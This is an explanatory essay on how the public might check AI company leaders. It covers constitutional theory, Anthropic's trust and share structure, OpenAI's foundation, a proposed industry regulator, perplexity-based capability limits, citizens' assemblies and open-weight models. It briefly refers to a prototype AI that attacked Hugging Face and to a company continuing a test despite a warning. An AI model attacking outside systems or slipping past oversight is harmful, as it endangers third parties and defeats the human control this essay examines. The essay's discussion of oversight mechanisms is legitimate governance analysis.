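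Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected Trump to veto any regulation they passed. A federal law might also override state laws. Anthropic proposed in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a federal law should do this only for the specific safety functions it covers. If Congress overrode SB 53 without a comparable replacement, Californians would lose the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

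The objections about China and cost are much stronger against a power to block models or slow the whole field than against a ban on misleading the public. A Chinese competitor gains little when an American company must have reasonable grounds for its safety claims.

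## Can the public limit the power of AI leaders instead of trusting them?

Inspections and penalties for lying help the public find out whether AI leaders deserve trust, but some people think the public should instead ask who could stop a leader who turned out to be dishonest or mistaken. They believe nobody should hold a power that only their own character restrains. Olson quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who thought Dario Amodei was sincere but wrote, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." Some insiders say something similar. Mai (2026), in *Trusting machines*, reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, appeared beside Pope Leo XIV in May and argued that AI safety cannot be left solely to the organisations that develop AI.

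### Three arguments for checks

James Madison defended the proposed US constitution in *Federalist 51*, published in February 1788. If men were angels, he wrote, no government would be necessary, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. Since people are not angels, he wanted each branch of government to have the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others, writing that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who guards the Senate's powers out of vanity still restrains the president, so the scheme can work even if few officials are sincere.

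Madison considered elections the main control on a government and treated these internal checks as a supplement. AI companies have customers and investors but no electorate, so the public would have to rely more on internal checks.

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to unchecked power even when its holder never abuses it. He belongs to the republican tradition, which understands political liberty as independence from arbitrary power, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On the rival view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit gives the example of the Stamp Act, a British tax on the American colonies. Parliament repealed it in the 1760s but declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists complained that they still had a boss, even if it was a "kindly boss".

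If Pettit is right, proof of an AI leader's good intentions would not remove the objection to the leader's power, because everyone else would still depend on those intentions. His argument applies most clearly to deliberate uses of power, such as deciding who may use a model and for what. A decision to expose strangers to the risk of a laboratory accident may also be domination, though the accident itself is not.

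The sociologist Piotr Sztompka (1997) argues in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy* that checks can also create trust, and that democracies build a culture of trust by making distrust part of their institutions. Elections, fixed terms and independent courts all assume that officials may misbehave, and people can trust an official more easily when they know a court could intervene. Sztompka adds that checks work best when people use them sparingly, for serious breaches. This fits Baier's view of trust, since having the power to inspect someone damages trust less than secretly following their car every day.

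Some evidence counts against this theory. Sztompka later noted in *Worrying about trust* that trust in rulers had been falling even as democracy spread around the world. Good checks may be necessary for trust but not sufficient, or they may expose faults that rulers used to hide.

### Would leaders manage without limits?

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether the world's elite decision-makers would handle human-level AI well without special efforts by people worried about it. He set out a hopeful argument, based on one by the researcher Carl Shulman, though neither necessarily accepted all of it. Visible signs would probably precede advanced AI. Elites would respond to those signs, as they had to the danger from asteroids, partly to protect themselves. Their response would be good enough, since they could consult the best experts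 and use early AI systems to help make later ones safe.

Muehlhauser was not very comforted. He thought there was more than a 10% chance that no visible signs would come first. He also pointed out that elites often fail despite plenty of warning, citing the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War.

Warning signs have since appeared, but the response has been mixed. After the attack on Hugging Face, the leaders of four companies agreed that development should slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* reports that the White House played down the risks and argued that a slowdown would help China. OpenAI staff had seen a warning in June and let the test continue. Limits are therefore most useful if they apply before everyone in charge agrees there is a danger.

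### Checks need people too

People run every check, and they may be careless or biased. From 2000 the financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. The Commission had the power to examine Madoff's business and used it, but its inexperienced staff never confirmed his supposed trades with anyone else. Some discounted Markopolos because they saw him as a competitor who wanted a reward, and the fraud continued until Madoff confessed in 2008.

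Critics of AI leaders could make the same mistake. People who reject every warning from someone with a stake will reject true ones, though it is reasonable to ask how a company would profit from its own warning. Suppose AI leaders give ten warnings and only one is true. If effective precautions cost $1 billion per warning and ignoring the true one costs $200 billion, heeding all ten costs $190 billion less than ignoring them all. With these invented figures, precautions are worth taking as long as more than one warning in 200 is true. The calculation would change if heeding a warning also gave the company that issued it a lasting advantage.

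Distrust can also undermine the institutions that are supposed to act on it. For example, people who trust courts no more than companies will learn nothing from a verdict against a company. Frega (2024), in *Political elites and the democratic duty to trust the people*, notes that even writers who value citizens' mistrust of elites admit that it is healthy only when citizens also have basic trust in democratic institutions.

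The philosopher Thomas Simpson raised a related difficulty for Pettit's ideal in 2017. He argued that people strong enough to restrain the powerful could also unite to dominate someone, so no arrangement completely removes the possibility of domination. A more realistic aim is to prevent anyone from abusing power without the cooperation of many people whose interests differ.

### Who could stop whom?

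The table compares six ways of limiting AI leaders' power. Some exist already and others are proposals.

| Device | Who could stop whom | On what evidence | What the public must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees can replace most directors, who can dismiss the chief executive | Company information and outside evaluations | Trustees who choose their own successors |
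| OpenAI's foundation | Its board can replace the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release | Internal safety reports | Directors who mostly also run the company's board |
| Self-regulatory body | The body could penalise companies | Inspections and incident reports | Its independence from the companies that fund it |
| Agreed capability limits | Companies would restrain one another | A shared measurement | That the measure tracks danger and nobody hides a model |
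| Citizens' assembly | Nobody, unless a government or company agrees to be bound | Expert testimony | The organisers and their choice of experts |
| Open-weight models | Users can abandon a company, but nobody can recall a copy | The model itself | Everyone who downloads it |

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty makes it easier for directors to put safety before profit but does not force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

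The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to help enforce that purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested and says they can elect and remove a majority of the board. In Madison's terms, trustees who own no shares have less motive to approve a reckless release, but it is less clear what personal motive they have to fight one.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and an empty fifth seat. The trustees are Neil Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this group looks suited to good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees could take advice on safety,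 but they would have to recognize when they need it.

Their power is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee alarmed by a new model would mainly have to either persuade the directors to act or replace them. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, adds that the trust can block some important decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed when the article appeared.

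The seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Lichtenberg explains that this share lasts until fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot restrain the founders unless the founders are divided.

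The trust's majority on the board depends on one of its four seats. Without that seat, the trust's directors and the others would be tied at three each. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for the seat and let employees decide. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

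In October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that the chief executive, Amodei, could break ties under the rules in force before the share sale. The trustees could have changed this by filling the seat, but until they did, he could win a vote that split the board evenly.

Letting employees decide guards against trustees who misuse their power. But many employees own shares and would lose money if the company stopped a profitable project. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and Mai argues that the attempt failed because investors, employees and partners had more power in practice. Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure.

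### OpenAI's foundation

Under the structure OpenAI has had since October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that sells ChatGPT and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that directors would not consider shareholders' profits when making safety decisions.

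The foundation has more direct power over releases than Anthropic's trust has, but its motives are more mixed. It received about 26% of the company's shares, so the money it can give to charity grows with the company's value. Nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, so they would have had to discipline themselves. The attorneys general are a better check in this respect, because they answer to voters and gain nothing from a higher share price.

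Outsiders cannot easily tell whether either body works. If trustees never intervene, the company may be behaving well, as Sztompka would hope, or the trustees may be inattentive. Both bodies could help by publishing each year what they asked to see, whether the company refused, and which decisions they changed.

### A regulator run by the industry

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, proposes that Congress authorise a self-regulatory organisation for AI. The organisation would fund and certify evaluators, set rules, respond to incidents and enforce standards. The Commerce Department could oversee it, with help from other departments and the intelligence agencies.

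The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, charges American stockbrokers fees, writes rules for them and can ban them from the business. A similar body for AI could hire specialists more easily than a government department can. Unlike the nonprofit evaluator METR, it could inspect companies without their permission.

Vinh Nguyen sees a danger that companies will capture their outside reviewers. Companies have often paid the organisations that review them and hired away their staff. He wants companies to disclose the terms of these reviews and to support a separate non-profit that would pay the evaluators. He also wants legal protection for evaluators and strict conflict-of-interest rules for any experts the companies lend them.

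Congress would have to give the new body real powers. Olson calls the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, "largely toothless". Meta promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its advice on policy.

A regulator with legal powers can still miss what happens outside its jurisdiction. The brokers' regulator and its predecessor examined Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business they did not supervise. An AI regulator that covered only released models would have had no authority over the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

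### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman argued that even perfectly aligned AI might be "vastly beyond our understanding" and therefore beyond human control (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

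A limit of this kind has an advantage over an assurance that a model is safe, because nobody has to know the model's aims to enforce it. Similarly, the police can enforce a speed limit without deciding whether a driver is skilful.

The companies would need a number to agree on. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n words that actually came next, then

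perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For example, if a model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of those probabilities is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

An inspector could test how well every company's model predicts the same unpublished text. That would be more like remeasuring a chimney in Gujarat than judging whether a model is deceptive. But training that rewards success can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

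The proposal also leaves open what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Its rivals could punish it by abandoning the limit too, but this would also harm the public. To detect cheating, inspectors would have to look for undeclared models, perhaps by checking how a company used its computers.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up human control. That was easy to write, but they could make it more credible by announcing a limit for OpenAI's own models and letting an outside evaluator check it. Anthropic may not be the first to limit itself either, since Mowshowitz takes its share filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone.

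### Asking citizens

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear from experts, discuss a question and vote on it. Between 2016 and 2018, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens considered several questions, including the country's constitutional ban on abortion. It recommended changing the ban, and voters repealed it in a 2018 referendum.

Companies would find it hard to fill a random panel with their supporters, and the panel does not need to be large. If 60% of adults would support a rule after hearing the evidence, there is about a 97% chance that most of a random panel of 100 would support it too. But many people decline to take part, so organisers have to make sure that those who accept still resemble the public.

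An assembly would be poor at judging whether a monitor works, but better at deciding how much risk a given benefit is worth, a question on which engineers have no special authority. Frega argues that political elites have a duty to trust citizens to be competent and willing participants unless there is a good reason not to. This duty arguably extends to company leaders if they make decisions that affect everyone.

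So far, AI companies have mostly asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic used the views of about 1,000 Americans to write principles for an experimental model, but it remained free to ignore those principles in its products. A citizens' assembly would limit a company's power only if a law, or a commitment the company could not easily withdraw, gave the assembly's decisions some effect.

### Spreading the technology

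Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Olson reports that the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft, Jensen Huang and Satya Nadella, support such models, and that some businesses use them to save money and to protect themselves from frontier companies that may become competitors. A business that runs its own copy does not have to rely on the developer's goodwill to keep using the model.

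However, most people with a copy of one model still could not build the next one. Chinese start-ups make most of the best open models, so switching to them would leave many users relying on a different group of designers they cannot check. Researchers can examine an open model's weights, but cannot yet reliably predict its behavior from them.

Dispersing power works best against abuses that require one group to be much stronger than everyone else, and works badly against harm that a single user could cause. Suppose each of three companies has a 1% chance of causing a particular disaster in a year. If the risks are independent, the total risk is about 3%. If 1,000 organisations each had a 0.1% chance, the total would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. These figures are invented, and wider access might also improve defences, but many careful organisations can together be more dangerous than a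 few less careful companies.

Madison wrote in *Federalist 51* that a government must be able to control the people it governs, but that its constitution must also "oblige it to control itself". Open-weight models reduce the power of AI companies, but they make it harder for anyone to control what users do. They also weaken agreements among the leading companies because, as Vinh Nguyen points out, customers can keep adopting Chinese models even if American laboratories slow down.

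### Would restraint protect the leaders?

Critics such as David Sacks object that a slowdown would preserve the leading companies' advantage. Whether they are right depends on the kind of restraint, because a common speed limit protects the leader more than a fixed ceiling does. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B. If both must work at half speed, B will need a year to reach A's present level, and A will still be ahead. If both must stop at A's present level, B can catch up in six months.

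Even a ceiling could keep out newcomers if passing it required safeguards that only rich companies could afford. The companies that designed those safeguards would, in effect, decide who could compete with them. If several companies did catch up, the public might face a few leading companies instead of one, with no more control than before.

These are good reasons to keep leading companies from writing the terms alone. A public body could set the limits, apply the strictest ones only near the frontier, and let each limit expire unless it renewed it after open hearings. Smaller rivals, customers and makers of open models could challenge the evidence for each limit. Many would act from self-interest, but self-interest also gives competitors a strong motive to look for secret breaches that would hurt them.
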